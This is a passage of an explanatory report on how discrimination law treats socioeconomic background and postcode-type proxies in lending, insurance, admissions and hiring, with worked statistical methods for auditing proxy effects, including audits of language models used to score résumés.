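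In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 lists nine protected characteristics, and neither social class nor address is among them. The Act also contains a duty on public bodies to consider how their strategic decisions could reduce inequalities that result from socio-economic disadvantage. This duty took effect in Scotland in 2018 and in Wales in 2021. Individuals can't sue for compensation if a public body breaches it.

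A postcode rule can still be unlawful in these places because of who lives in the postcode. In a Bulgarian case that the Court of Justice decided in 2015, an electricity company had put its meters at least six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district and at normal height elsewhere. The court held that this could be discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin, and that a shopkeeper in the district who wasn't Roma could complain of it too. Residents of a poor district with no particular ethnic make-up would have had no such claim.

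### Disparate impact in the United States

No federal US law on credit or housing bars discrimination against people because they grew up poor. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. It also covers applicants who receive income from public assistance, but this doesn't extend to applicants whose parents received it but who don't themselves. A challenge to an input that reflects socioeconomic background therefore usually has to show harm to a racial group or to women.

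Disparate impact is the US counterpart of indirect discrimination. It allows a claim, without proof of intent, against a neutral policy that falls more heavily on a protected group and has no adequate justification. An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". An order can't repeal a statute, so agencies have been rewriting their own regulations.

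For credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), provides that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The Bureau argues that the Act lacks the kind of language about effects that courts have found in other statutes. The earlier regulation relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, which stated that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices.

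The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May to overturn it but did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. Written arguments run until 12 January 2027, and an appeal is likely whoever wins.

Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them. The change mostly affects credit cards, car finance and personal loans (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). A lender that applied one postcode rule to all its products could still face a federal disparate-impact claim over its mortgages but, under the new regulation, not over its credit cards.

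The housing department has proposed to remove its disparate-impact regulations and leave the question to the courts. In August 2026, HUD (2026) extended that proposal to its rules for organisations that receive federal housing money, with comments due by 9 October. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* notes that the Act's protection would remain without the regulation but would be harder to enforce. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal funds in December 2025, according to National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Education Department did the same in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

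State law has become more important as a result. The *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' trade group, lists Illinois and New Jersey among the states that have preserved or strengthened disparate-impact liability in lending, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September stating that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections.

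### Duties to test

Insurance in the US is regulated mainly by the states, and two of them have gone further than most in asking insurers to check their models. Colorado's 2021 law covers data that insurers use to supplement or replace traditional underwriting factors. The Casualty Actuarial Society gives credit scores and shopping patterns as examples. Colorado first applied its governance rules to life insurers, then extended them to car and health insurers, with full compliance due by July 2026.

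The law defines discrimination as unfair when the use of data correlated with membership of a protected group leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, and that outcome exceeds the reasonable correlation with insurance losses and costs. The protected characteristics include race, sex and disability, but not socioeconomic background.

Colorado has been slower to specify the test. Its regulation requires insurers to describe their quantitative testing in annual reports. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* explains that the state has waived this requirement for life, car and health insurers until it adopts testing standards.

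New York set out its expectations for insurers' use of AI and external consumer data in a circular letter of July 2024. Alston & Bird (2024) describe a three-step assessment that insurers have to document. The insurer first checks whether a model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If so, the insurer looks for a legitimate explanation, and if it finds one, it must still search for a less discriminatory alternative. Under the letter, insurers should also assess whether external data act as a proxy for a protected characteristic (Orrick, *NYDFS issues guidance on AI insurance discrimination*, 2024).

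EU data protection law strictly limits the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, health and religion, which has been an obstacle to testing. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, widens an exception for bias testing in the AI Act. The exception previously covered only companies that develop high-risk systems, but now also covers organisations that use those systems, and the developers and users of other AI systems. They must show that the test is strictly necessary and that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must also delete the sensitive data afterwards and not let other parties access it, which could complicate an outside audit.

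The amendment allows those it newly covers to test for bias but does not require them to. Developers of high-risk systems do have a duty to look for bias, though the amendment postpones that duty. In its reasons for the change, the European Union mentions risk-scoring tools that can keep people from public services.

Auditors who study socioeconomic background may not need this exception, because parents' occupations, family income and free school meals do not legally count as sensitive data. The ordinary rules on personal data apply.

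### What a claimant must prove about causes

In the classic test for direct discrimination, as Binkyte and colleagues describe it, a court considers whether the outcome would have been different "but for" the person's protected characteristic. This causal test resembles estimating the effect of A on the decision, and it raises the same problem of what else to hold fixed.

Indirect discrimination and disparate impact require a different causal link, from the rule to the disparity. The UK Supreme Court explained this in *Essop v Home Office* (2017). Ethnic minority candidates passed a civil service promotion test at 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The court held that the claimants only had to show that the test put the group at a disadvantage, not explain the reason. In a 2015 housing case, the US Supreme Court likewise required claimants to identify the policy that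 causes the disparity, and warned that a statistical imbalance alone is insufficient. In a Quebec case that same year, Canada's Supreme Court preferred the term "connection" for the link between the protected ground and the harm, which need not be strictly causal.

| Rule | Does it protect background? | What someone has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France | residence and economic vulnerability | unfavourable treatment on that ground, or a neutral rule that disadvantages the group |
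| Quebec | social condition | a connection between the ground and the harm |
| Great Britain | no | for indirect discrimination, that the rule disadvantages a protected group |
| US mortgages | no | for disparate impact, that a policy causes the disparity |
| Other US credit, federal rule | only public-assistance income | intentional discrimination |
| Colorado insurance | no | a correlation and a disparity beyond what losses explain |
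| New York insurance | no | a disparity, then its explanation and the alternatives |
| EU AI Act, bias testing | no separate rule | no set method, causal or statistical |

None of these rules requires anyone to show why an input predicts the outcome, but the question usually comes up when an organisation tries to justify its own rule. A lender accused of racial discrimination might say that postcode predicts default, and the claimant could answer that it predicts nothing among people of the same background. The lender could also use background, by showing that equally poor applicants face the same refusal rate whatever their race. In Britain, *Essop* means that this explanation doesn't defeat the claim by itself, though it may help the lender justify the rule. In Quebec, the same explanation would be evidence for a complaint about social condition.

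## Measuring how much of an input's predictive power is background

An organisation that has to justify an input usually points out that it predicts the outcome. An auditor can then ask how much of that predictive power would remain if the model also included each person's socioeconomic background (S). Insurance regulators and university admissions researchers have both tried to measure this, mostly with a test that uses two regressions.

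### The coefficient-shift test

The auditor first regresses the outcome (Y) on the inputs, leaving out background (S), and records the weight on the suspect input (X). The auditor then adds S, keeping the same people and the same other inputs, and records the weight again. In the omitted-variable formula, the first weight is b + cd and the second is b. The difference, cd, is the coefficient shift, the part of X's first weight that comes from its association with background.

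If the lender's flagged district is only a stand-in for background, the weight on the district falls from 12 percentage points to 0. If the district is a partial cause of default, as in the mixture case, the weight falls from 12 to 6, a relative shift of 50%. If the district is the real cause, the weight stays at 12. An auditor concerned about a protected attribute adds A instead of S and reads the result the same way.

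Many lenders use logistic regression, in which each weight determines how much an input multiplies the odds of default (the chance of defaulting divided by the chance of repaying). These weights can change when the auditor adds S, even if there is no confounding. Suppose half of all applicants are poor, both in the district and outside it, so background is unrelated to postcode. Living in the district raises the default rate from 10% to 50% among better-off applicants and from 50% to 90% among poor ones. Within each background, that multiplies the odds by 9. Among all applicants, the rate rises from 30% to 70%, which multiplies the odds by only 5.4. Adding S therefore increases the district's weight. The default rate rises by 40 percentage points within each background and overall, so it's safer to compare average predicted rates than logistic weights.

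### When the shift measures confounding

The shift measures confounding if background affects both the input and the outcome (X ← S → Y) and the input doesn't affect background. This holds whether or not the input also affects the outcome (X → Y). For example, if background is measured by a parent's job when the applicant was 14, the applicant's present postcode can't affect it.

The applicant's present income may not be background, because the district they live in can affect it. Suppose jobs are scarce in the district, so that 80% of residents have low incomes, compared with 20% of people elsewhere. Suppose also that 30% of people with low incomes default, compared with 10% of the rest. The graph is then X → W → Y, where the district (X) affects income (W), which affects default (Y). Adding income to the regression reduces the weight on the district from 12 points to 0. An auditor who treated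 income as background would conclude that the district has no effect, even though moving someone out of it would lower their risk by 12 points.

The weight that remains after the auditor adds S isn't necessarily an effect of X either. If a factory closure made people move to the district and also left them unable to repay, some of the weight would remain. And if background distorts the label, the shift in weight reflects how background relates to the recorded label rather than to the true outcome. The benefit office with biased inspections would also see its 12 points fall to 0, even though its poor claimants overclaim no more often than anyone else.

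### Credit scores in car insurance

US car insurers commonly charge more to people with poor credit histories, because those people make more claims. Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission to find out whether credit-based scores were acting as proxies for protected characteristics. FTC (2007) analysed 2000 and 2001 policies from five insurers, which had 27% of the market according to the trade publication insideARM.

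The agency first checked whether scores predict claims among people of the same race or ethnicity, and among people from neighbourhoods with similar incomes. They did, so the scores were not purely a proxy for these characteristics. It then checked whether the groups' claims differed, since a score can't predict claims by acting as a proxy for a characteristic unrelated to them. After allowing for ordinary risk factors other than the score, insurers paid out 48% more to African Americans than to non-Hispanic white customers for bodily injury, and 43% more for collisions.

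Finally, the agency ran the coefficient-shift test. It compared customers in the lowest tenth of scores with those in the highest tenth, before and after adding race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to the model.

| Type of cover | Risk of lowest tenth relative to highest | With the controls added | Share of the extra risk that disappears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bodily injury | 2.20 | 2.10 | 8% |
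| Collision | 2.03 | 1.93 | 10% |
| Comprehensive | 1.95 | 1.74 | 22% |

For a fourth type, damage to other people's property, the controls did not reduce the effect of scores. The figure for comprehensive cover, which includes theft, is the least reliable because the agency had no good measure of how theft risk varies from place to place.

The agency also found that using scores raised the average predicted risk of African Americans by 10% and of Hispanics by 4.2%. With the weights from the model that included the controls, the increases were 8.9% and 3.5%. So about a ninth of the increase for African Americans, and a sixth of the increase for Hispanics, was a proxy effect. Other inputs had proxy effects too. For example, using the number of years a customer had been with the company raised African Americans' predicted risk by 0.4% without the controls and 0.1% with them.

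This is better evidence about race than about background. The agency took race from Social Security records but had no individual incomes, so it used the median income of each person's census tract. Once the model included the other risk factors, that median hardly predicted claims, except that customers in low-income areas had 16% higher costs for comprehensive cover. A control that barely predicts the outcome can't produce much of a shift. Family income might have produced a larger shift, since a rough stand-in for a concept does not fully control for it, as Supply Side Liberal's *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs is Harder than You Think* (2019) explains.

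Both sides of the credit-score debate claimed support from the report. Insurance Journal's *FTC Finds Use of Credit Helps Consumers, Insurer Group Says* (2007) reports that insurers took it to show that scores have little effect as a proxy for race and ethnicity. In a response published by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), consumer and civil rights advocates accused the FTC of playing down the racial impact it had found and pointed out that other factors might explain why scores predict claims. One of the FTC's five commissioners dissented because she distrusted the data.

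The insurers were right about the size of the shift, given the controls, but a small shift can coexist with a large disparity. In the same data, 26% of African Americans were in the lowest tenth of scores and only 3% were in the highest. The advocates were also right that the cause was unsettled, since the FTC concluded that nobody had clearly established why scores predict risk.

The agency then tried to build better scores, starting from a baseline model that used 15 facts from credit files. When it chose the facts again with race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income in the regression, 13 of the 15 were the same. The new scores predicted claims about as well, and the gaps between racial groups were almost unchanged. A third model avoided facts that differ a lot by race, such as missed payments. This cut the share of African Americans in the lowest tenth of scores from 27% to 14%, but the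 scores predicted claims much less well. Removing a proxy effect therefore changes scores much less than removing a disparity does, at least when the proxy effect is as small as it was here.

### From a research method to a draft rule

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, turned the two regressions into a general method. Their data came from a US programme that predicts which unemployed people will need the most help to find work. They fit the model with the forbidden characteristics included, then give everyone the average value of each, as Žliobaitė later did with her invented salaries. They argue that contentious inputs such as zip codes can then stay in the model without their proxy effects, and that this loses less accuracy than banning the inputs. Prince and Schwarcz include models of this kind among their possible legal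 responses to proxy discrimination.

Colorado came closest to making such a test compulsory. In September 2023 its Division of Insurance published a draft rule for life insurers, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, with separate sections on testing approvals, premiums and individual variables. Under the draft, insurers would have to test every year for unfair discrimination by race or ethnicity (Mayer Brown, 2023). In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) interpret the draft as requiring both a check for price gaps between groups with similar risk and a coefficient-shift test of suspected proxies.

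The draft has not been finalized. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) found no update to it after two years, and in June 2026 Colorado renewed its waiver on reporting such tests, according to ResourcePro.

A test limited to race and ethnicity can also miss socioeconomic background entirely. If the lender's flagged district had the same ethnic mix as everywhere else, adding ethnicity to the regression would leave the weight on postcode at 12 points, no matter how much of that weight came from poverty.

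### Thirty-four insurers in Illinois

Huang and Hooker argue that auditors have been miscalculating the uncertainty in these tests. They demonstrate this with quotes that the news organisation ProPublica collected from 34 car insurers for 923 Illinois zip codes. Every quote is for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit and a 2016 Toyota Camry. In 104 of the zip codes, at least half of residents are not white.

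The first test measures the price gap between minority and white zip codes. For each insurer, Huang and Hooker regress the logarithm of the price on whether the zip code is majority-minority, controlling for the state's figure for average claim costs in the area and for whether the zip code is in Chicago. To pass, an insurer has to show that its gap is smaller than 5% of the average premium ($18.51) and that the ratio of prices is between 0.80 and 1.25. The burden of proof is on the insurer, because too little data can't produce a pass. All 34 insurers failed. They charged $34 to $158 a year more in minority zip codes than in white zip codes with comparable risk. The insurers with the smallest gaps met the ratio limit and failed only on the dollar limit.

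A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically move if the auditor drew a new sample. The ordinary formula assumes that prices scatter around the fitted line at random, by about the same amount everywhere. But a pricing system gives the same driver at the same address the same quote every time, so there is no random scatter. The distances from the line come from differences between the insurer's formula and the auditor's simpler one, and they may well be larger in minority zip codes. Huang and Hooker therefore use a "sandwich" estimator, which accounts for the actual distance at each point. The corrected standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the ordinary ones. The price gaps were so large that the correction didn't change any of the conclusions about them.

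The correction matters much more for the coefficient shift. The two regressions use the same prices, so their weights tend to be too high or too low together, and most of the error cancels when the auditor subtracts one from the other:

Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2 Cov(φ, φ′)

Here φ and φ′ are the weights before and after adding the protected attribute, Var is the variance (the square of the standard error), and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two weights move together. According to Huang and Hooker, standard practice leaves out the last term. When they tested the weight on the state's risk figure, the standard formula flagged none of the 34 insurers. With the covariance included, the standard error falls by 92% on average and all 34 shifts are statistically significant. For 16 insurers the weight also changes by more than 10%, the minimum Huang and Hooker chose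 for formally flagging a proxy.

The FTC avoided this mistake in 2007 by rerunning both of its regressions on 500 random resamples of the data and looking at how the difference varied, which accounts for the covariance automatically.

The 34 significant shifts add little information beyond the 34 price gaps, because an insurer with a price gap will always have a shift too. By the algebra of regression, the shift equals the price gap (in logarithms) multiplied by a number that describes how minority zip codes are distributed across levels of risk. That number is the same for every insurer because they all quoted for the same 923 zip codes. It is about 0.092 for the four companies whose published figures allow the calculation.

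The 10% rule flags USAA Casualty, even though its gap of $35 is the second smallest, but does not flag Metropolitan Group Property and Casualty, whose shift of 9.3% implies a gap of roughly $120. This happens because the relative shift divides by the weight on risk, which is much smaller for USAA Casualty.

A more basic problem is that the test can miss background's contribution when it is run on prices. The FTC's regressions predicted claims, so they could show whether some of the scores' predictive power came from race. Suppose an auditor instead regresses the first lender's predicted risks, 26% and 14%, on the district and finds a weight of 12 points. Adding background leaves the weight at 12, because the district alone determines the prediction. The test would show no shift even though the district's entire weight comes from background. A shift in a price regression means that the auditor's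 list of inputs is incomplete (or has the wrong mathematical form), and that what it misses varies with the protected attribute. In Illinois, the missing part probably includes each insurer's own ratings of territories. To learn whether those ratings reflect real causes of accidents, an auditor would need the insurers' claims.

Huang and Hooker present the Illinois results as an illustration rather than a judgment of any company. The data describe neighbourhoods, so they can't show how an insurer treats a minority driver and a white driver on the same street. The claim costs are averages across insurers for 2012–2014, while the quotes date from 2017, and the insurance industry disputed ProPublica's use of them. The regressions also contain no measure of income, so some of the $34 to $158 could be a difference between poor and rich zip codes, and these figures can't show how much.

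### Unaware and aware prices

A shift in a weight is hard to translate into what anybody pays. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026), in *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*, calculate the effect for each customer instead, by comparing two prices. The unaware price is the best prediction of a customer's costs from the permitted inputs alone. The aware price comes from a model that also includes the sensitive variable, which is then averaged out. With background as the sensitive variable, they are:

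Unaware price = Σₛ E(Y | x, s) P(s | x)

Aware price = Σₛ E(Y | x, s) P(s)

E(Y | x, s) is the average cost of people with inputs x and background s. The second line is the backdoor adjustment formula, so the two prices differ only in the mix of backgrounds they use. Côté and colleagues call the first price minus the second the customer's proxy vulnerability. When background has two values, it is

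[E(Y | x, S=1) − E(Y | x, S=0)] × [P(S=1 | x) − P(S=1)]

The first bracket measures how much background matters for people with these inputs, and the second measures how much the inputs reveal about background. Proxy vulnerability is zero if either bracket is zero. For the lender, it is 0.20 × (0.8 − 0.5) = +6 points in the district, and it is −6 points outside the district.

Côté and colleagues applied this to about 768,000 vehicles that one company insured in Québec in 2016 and 2017. The outcome was the cost of damage in accidents where the customer was at fault, which averaged about $190 a year. The 16 permitted inputs described the driver, the vehicle and the location. The sensitive variable was a low credit score, which about 40% of the sample had. They chose it because it is linked to income, race and gender, and so can serve as a rough marker of economic insecurity.

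Proxy vulnerability averages almost zero across all customers but varies widely between groups. Among drivers with less than three years' experience and no property insurance, 82% had low credit scores. Their unaware price was $536 and their aware price $468, so leaving credit scores out of the model would overcharge them by $68, or 14%. One group of drivers with at least 30 years' experience and property insurance would pay $16 too little. Côté and colleagues conclude that a rule that only banned credit scores could overcharge a vulnerable minority by 15–30% while giving most customers a small discount.

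No one paid these overcharges, because Québec insurers could use credit scores at the time and the company did. Aware prices would still have differed between customers with low and high scores. A measure of the distance between the two groups' prices was 62.7 for unaware prices and 49.9 for aware ones. Most of the gap remained because customers with low scores also tended to have other characteristics that predict claims, such as little driving experience.

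The 15–30% figure depends on Côté and colleagues' stated assumption that no unobserved variable confounds the relationships. This assumption is doubtful for credit scores because their example graph shows income as an unobserved common cause of credit history and claims. If a credit score only partly captures income, some of the effect of income stays in the aware price, and the true proxy effect could be larger than the estimate.

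It could also be smaller, because age affects credit scores too. Suppose there are 100 young drivers and 100 older ones, and half of each group is poor. Poor drivers have a 30% chance of a claim and better-off drivers 10%, whatever their age. All the poor drivers have low scores, but so do half of the better-off young drivers, who haven't had time to build up a credit record.

| | Low score | High score | Unaware prediction | Aware prediction |
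| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young | 75 people, 23.3% risk | 25 people, 10% risk | 20% | 18.3% |
| Older | 50 people, 30% risk | 50 people, 10% risk | 20% | 22.5% |

Age is unrelated to background here, so it can't be a proxy for it, and 20% is the right prediction for both young and older drivers. Yet by the method's estimate, the prediction is 1.7 points too high for young drivers and 2.5 points too low for older ones. This happens because age and background both affect the credit score, which makes it a collider. Among people with low scores, the young are less likely to be poor, so they look safer than they are. In Québec, inexperienced drivers had the highest proxy vulnerability of any group, and this effect may explain some of it. An auditor who had parents' occupations instead of credit scores would avoid the problem, because a driver's age doesn't affect their parents' occupations.

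### The admissions-test dispute

Researchers have used similar regressions to argue about the SAT, a US college admissions test. Universities use it because students with higher scores tend to get better grades. Critics reply that richer students have both higher scores and better grades, and that the test adds little predictive power beyond family background.

Jesse Rothstein's *College Performance Predictions and the SAT* (2004) examined how much SAT scores improve a forecast of first-year grades at the University of California when the forecast already uses high school grades. Rothstein then added the student's race and gender and the make-up of their high school, including its racial mix and parents' average education. These background characteristics accounted for a large part of the SAT's predictive power. He concluded that conventional studies overstated the test's contribution to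 accuracy by 150%, so his estimate was only 40% of the usual figure. Part of that reduction came from his different treatment of how students get into the sample.

The psychologists Paul Sackett, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2009) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Does Socioeconomic Status Explain the Relationship Between Admissions Tests and Post-Secondary Academic Performance?* They had funding from the College Board, which owns the SAT, and used its records from 41 colleges. They measured background by parents' education and family income. The correlation between scores and grades was 0.47, and controlling for background lowered it only to 0.44.

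Sackett and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.42 between background and SAT scores. Together, the three figures imply a correlation of about 0.19 between background and college grades. If background were related to grades only through what the SAT measures, we would expect a correlation of 0.42 × 0.47, or 0.20. So among students with the same score, those from richer families got hardly any better grades. This means c in the omitted-variable formula is close to zero, so adding background to a regression of grades on scores would barely change the weight on scores.

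The newest evidence from very selective colleges is consistent with this. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (John Friedman, Bruce Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) uses admissions and transcript records from several of the most selective private universities in the US. Among students of the same race, gender and socioeconomic status, test scores predicted first-year grades about four times as strongly as high school grades did. Disadvantaged students did not get better college grades than their scores predicted.

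Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Rothstein reports how much accuracy a university gains by adding the SAT to high school grades, which already contain much of the same information. Sackett and colleagues' main result is the correlation between the SAT and college grades, without accounting for high school grades. Background can account for a large share of the small gain in accuracy but only a small share of the whole correlation.

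The samples differ too. All of these studies have college grades only for students who enrolled, and admission is a collider, since a student with a low score usually needed some other strength to get in. Sackett and colleagues used a standard correction to estimate the correlation among all test takers. Rothstein argued that such corrections don't fit how universities select students. At the most selective colleges, nearly everyone had excellent high school grades, so those grades varied too little to predict much, and the SAT looks better by comparison. That result may not hold at a large public university.

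The choice of adjustment variables probably matters most. Parents' education and income describe a family, while the make-up of a high school is also related to its teaching, course options and how strictly teachers grade. An A from a school with demanding standards is a stronger sign of success at university than an A from elsewhere, and the SAT helps a university tell the two apart. Once Rothstein added the school's characteristics, the regression could make some of that distinction without the SAT. Race and gender, which Sackett and colleagues left out of their measure of background, may also have accounted for some of the SAT's predictive power.

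Whether this counts as confounding depends on the causal graph. Suppose academic preparation affects both test scores and grades, background affects preparation, and the score itself doesn't cause the grades. In this graph, adding background to the regression lowers the SAT's weight even if background affects grades only through preparation, because the score measures preparation imperfectly and background carries some extra information about it. For example, if differences in preparation account for 80% of the variance in scores, preparation has a correlation of 0.5 with background, and grades rise one for one with preparation, then adding background lowers the score's weight from 0.80 to 0.75. Rothstein's much larger drop suggests that imperfect measurement wasn't the only cause, but his regressions can't separate the effects of what schools teach from differences in the students who attend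 them.

A university could accept Sackett and colleagues' result and still admit few poor students. If scores and grades both reflect preparation, a low score correctly predicts that a poor applicant is likely to get lower grades. This is like the case where the district really does cause defaults. Disadvantaged applicants are less prepared partly because of the schools they could attend, and even if the coefficient doesn't shift, the university still has to decide whether it should count that against them.

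## Changing the inputs and watching the decision

Regressions on past records can leave the explanation of a pattern in doubt, as they did with the SAT. An auditor who can submit applications to a decision system can test one part of the graph, from the inputs to the decision, more directly. In a query audit, the auditor submits an application, changes one input, resubmits it and compares the decisions. The two applications, which differ only in the input under test, form a paired profile.

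### Cutting the arrows into an input

Suppose a lender's system gives every applicant 20 risk points, adds 10 for living in the flagged district and 50 for a missed payment, and refuses anyone with more than 75. Half of all applicants grew up poor. As in earlier examples, 80% of those who did live in the district and 60% have missed a payment, while both figures are 20% for other applicants. Among people of the same background, missed payments are equally common inside and outside the district.

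The average score is 22 points higher in the district than outside it, but the district itself accounts for only 10 of those points. More of the district's residents grew up poor, so 52% of residents have missed a payment, compared with 28% of people elsewhere. A missed payment adds 50 points to the score, so this difference raises the district's average by 50 × 0.24 = 12 points. These 12 points come from the backdoor path X ← S → missed payment → D, where X is the district.

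When an auditor types a postcode (X) into the form, its value depends only on the auditor's choice. This removes every arrow into X, including the one from background (S) and any from causes nobody has thought of, so the backdoor path disappears too. The two versions of the application score exactly 10 points apart. The auditor doesn't need to adjust for S or even have a record of it.

When a system always gives the same answer to the same application, an auditor can change an input and see the decisions with and without the change for a single applicant, which no experiment on people can do. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so their auditors either switch off the randomness or repeat each query many times.

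### What a single change leaves out

Explaining why the district has a weight of 10 points still requires data on outcomes and background, as in the coefficient-shift test. The query also leaves out any effect of the district on other inputs. If expensive transport there makes people miss payments, someone who moved in could eventually gain points for both the district and the missed payments. The auditor changed only the postcode on the form and left the payment record alone, so the query measures only the direct effect of X on D.

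The bigger problem for an audit of background is that growing up poor changes several inputs at once. Take an applicant who lives outside the district, has never missed a payment and scores 20. Changing the postcode alone raises the score to 30, and changing the payment record alone raises it to 70. The lender would approve both versions, so an auditor who tested one input at a time from this profile would find no effect on the decision. With both changes the score is 80, and the lender refuses. Living in the district and having missed a payment are both true of 48% of poor applicants (0.8 × 0.6) but only 4% of the others (0.2 × 0.2), so growing up poor raises the chance of refusal by 44 percentage points.

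An auditor who starts from real applications will notice more, including that changing the postcode would alter the decision for the 40% of applicants who have missed a payment. However, this is the effect of the district rather than the effect of socioeconomic background, which the auditor wanted to measure.

The auditor can query the system to learn how it treats every combination of inputs, but calculating the 44 points also requires knowing how background changes how common each combination is. Queries can't measure that, so the auditor needs a record of S for at least a sample of people, and a causal graph in which the differences between poor and other applicants are effects of background and not of something else, such as ethnicity. Judging a single applicant's case requires a full structural causal model. A system can pass every single-input test and still fail counterfactual fairness,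 which depends on changing everything that a different background would have changed.

Paired profiles also start from equal records, which people from different backgrounds often don't have. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) makes this point about race. Black applicants in the US are less able to turn their abilities into impressive résumés, and an experiment that gives everyone the same résumé leaves out that disadvantage. It would also leave out the disadvantage of a student who had to work in a shop while a richer one took an unpaid internship.

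In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) try to preserve the links between inputs. They generated 60,884 résumés from US population statistics, so that education, experience, names and home states vary with gender, race and age roughly as they do among real workers in five occupations. Four models that read text and four that read images scored the résumés. Yu and colleagues then split the effect of gender or race into a part through education and experience, a part through name and address, and a direct part. Both indirect parts were significant in 53 of 120 tests. In 6 tests, the direct and indirect effects cancelled out, so comparing average scores would have shown no effect.

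Yu and colleagues also report a direct effect in 49 of the 80 tests where the résumé did not state gender or race. This is odd, because a model that sees only a résumé can respond to gender only through something on it. They suggest that the models inferred gender or race from names or education, but their graph already treats those as mediators. They also merged categories of some variables to make the calculation stable. If names were among these variables, some of the effect of exact names would have been counted as direct.

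The graph has no variable for socioeconomic background. It counts education as a qualification, so if a model gives low scores to people whose families couldn't afford university, the method treats that as a legitimate effect.

### Names that signal race and class

The best-known paired profiles are résumés that differ only in the name. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with invented résumés and assigned the names at random. Résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks for interviews than those with Black-sounding names.

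Random assignment cuts every arrow into the name, so the names must have caused the gap in callbacks. But it leaves the arrows out of the name. An employer may take a name as a sign of race, of class or of both, which gives two paths:

name → perceived race → callback

name → perceived class → callback

A researcher who calls the whole gap an effect of race has to assume that the path through perceived class has no effect. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred social class from the names, but later studies of how people perceive names cast doubt on this assumption.

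Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 people in the US which race or ethnicity they associated with a series of first names, drawn from a set of 200. New York birth records supplied the race and education of the mothers who chose the names. Among mostly Black names, respondents identified 91.8% as Black in the lowest quarter for mothers' education, but only 59.5% in the highest. The pattern for White names was weaker and reversed, with 64.0% identified as White in the lowest quarter and 75.7% in the highest.

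About 92% of boys named DaQuan have Black mothers, and the same is true of boys named Jabari. But only 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari. A researcher who picks the names that people most reliably recognise as Black will therefore tend to pick names from less educated families.

The reverse choice causes a different problem. Suppose an employer's callback rate is 10 points lower for anyone it believes to be Black, and class makes no difference. If employers recognise names as Gaddis's respondents did, and never mistake a White name for a Black one, the callback gap would be 9.2 points for names given by the least educated mothers and 6.0 for names given by the most educated. A researcher might conclude that employers prefer middle-class Black applicants, when employers recognised fewer of them as Black.

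Gaddis counted 89 studies since 1970 that used names to signal race in applications and similar letters or emails. More than a third reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or from a popular list published in 2005. Auditors of language models have also reused names from earlier studies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used Bertrand and Mullainathan's lists, among others, for 24,024 pairs of Black and White candidates.

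Gaddis measured perceived race, but Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) measured perceived class directly in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, using five surveys with 11,530 respondents in total. On average, respondents assumed that people with Black names had less education and lower incomes than people with White or Asian names, and they ranked Hispanic names lower still. The surveys asked people to think about class, which an employer reading résumés may never do, so the path through perceived class could be weaker in real hiring.

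### Varying race and class separately

An auditor can separate the two signals by crossing them, so that every race cue appears with every class cue. Suppose an employer calls back these shares of applicants:

| | Middle-class cue | Working-class cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 12% | 8% |
| Black | 10% | 6% |

If one name suggested a White middle-class applicant to the employer and the other a Black working-class one, the gap would be 6 points. The crossed design shows that race accounts for 2 of those points and class for 4.

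*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) combined five two-valued attributes, including race, gender and education, into 32 profiles for each of three decisions: a loan, a final job interview and a rented home. White men without degrees had the lowest or second-lowest average rating in 46 of the 54 combinations of model and decision. An audit that varied only race or only education could not have found this. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* combined income, education, insurance, sex and ethnicity in the same way for 19 medical cases, and gave each version to Chinese language models 25 times.

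Stating someone's education doesn't fully determine their perceived class. In one survey, Crabtree and colleagues told 1,858 respondents that a named person had a high school degree, a bachelor's degree from a state university or one from an Ivy League university. Respondents placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names and the same degree. The difference was much smaller for Ivy League graduates but did not disappear.

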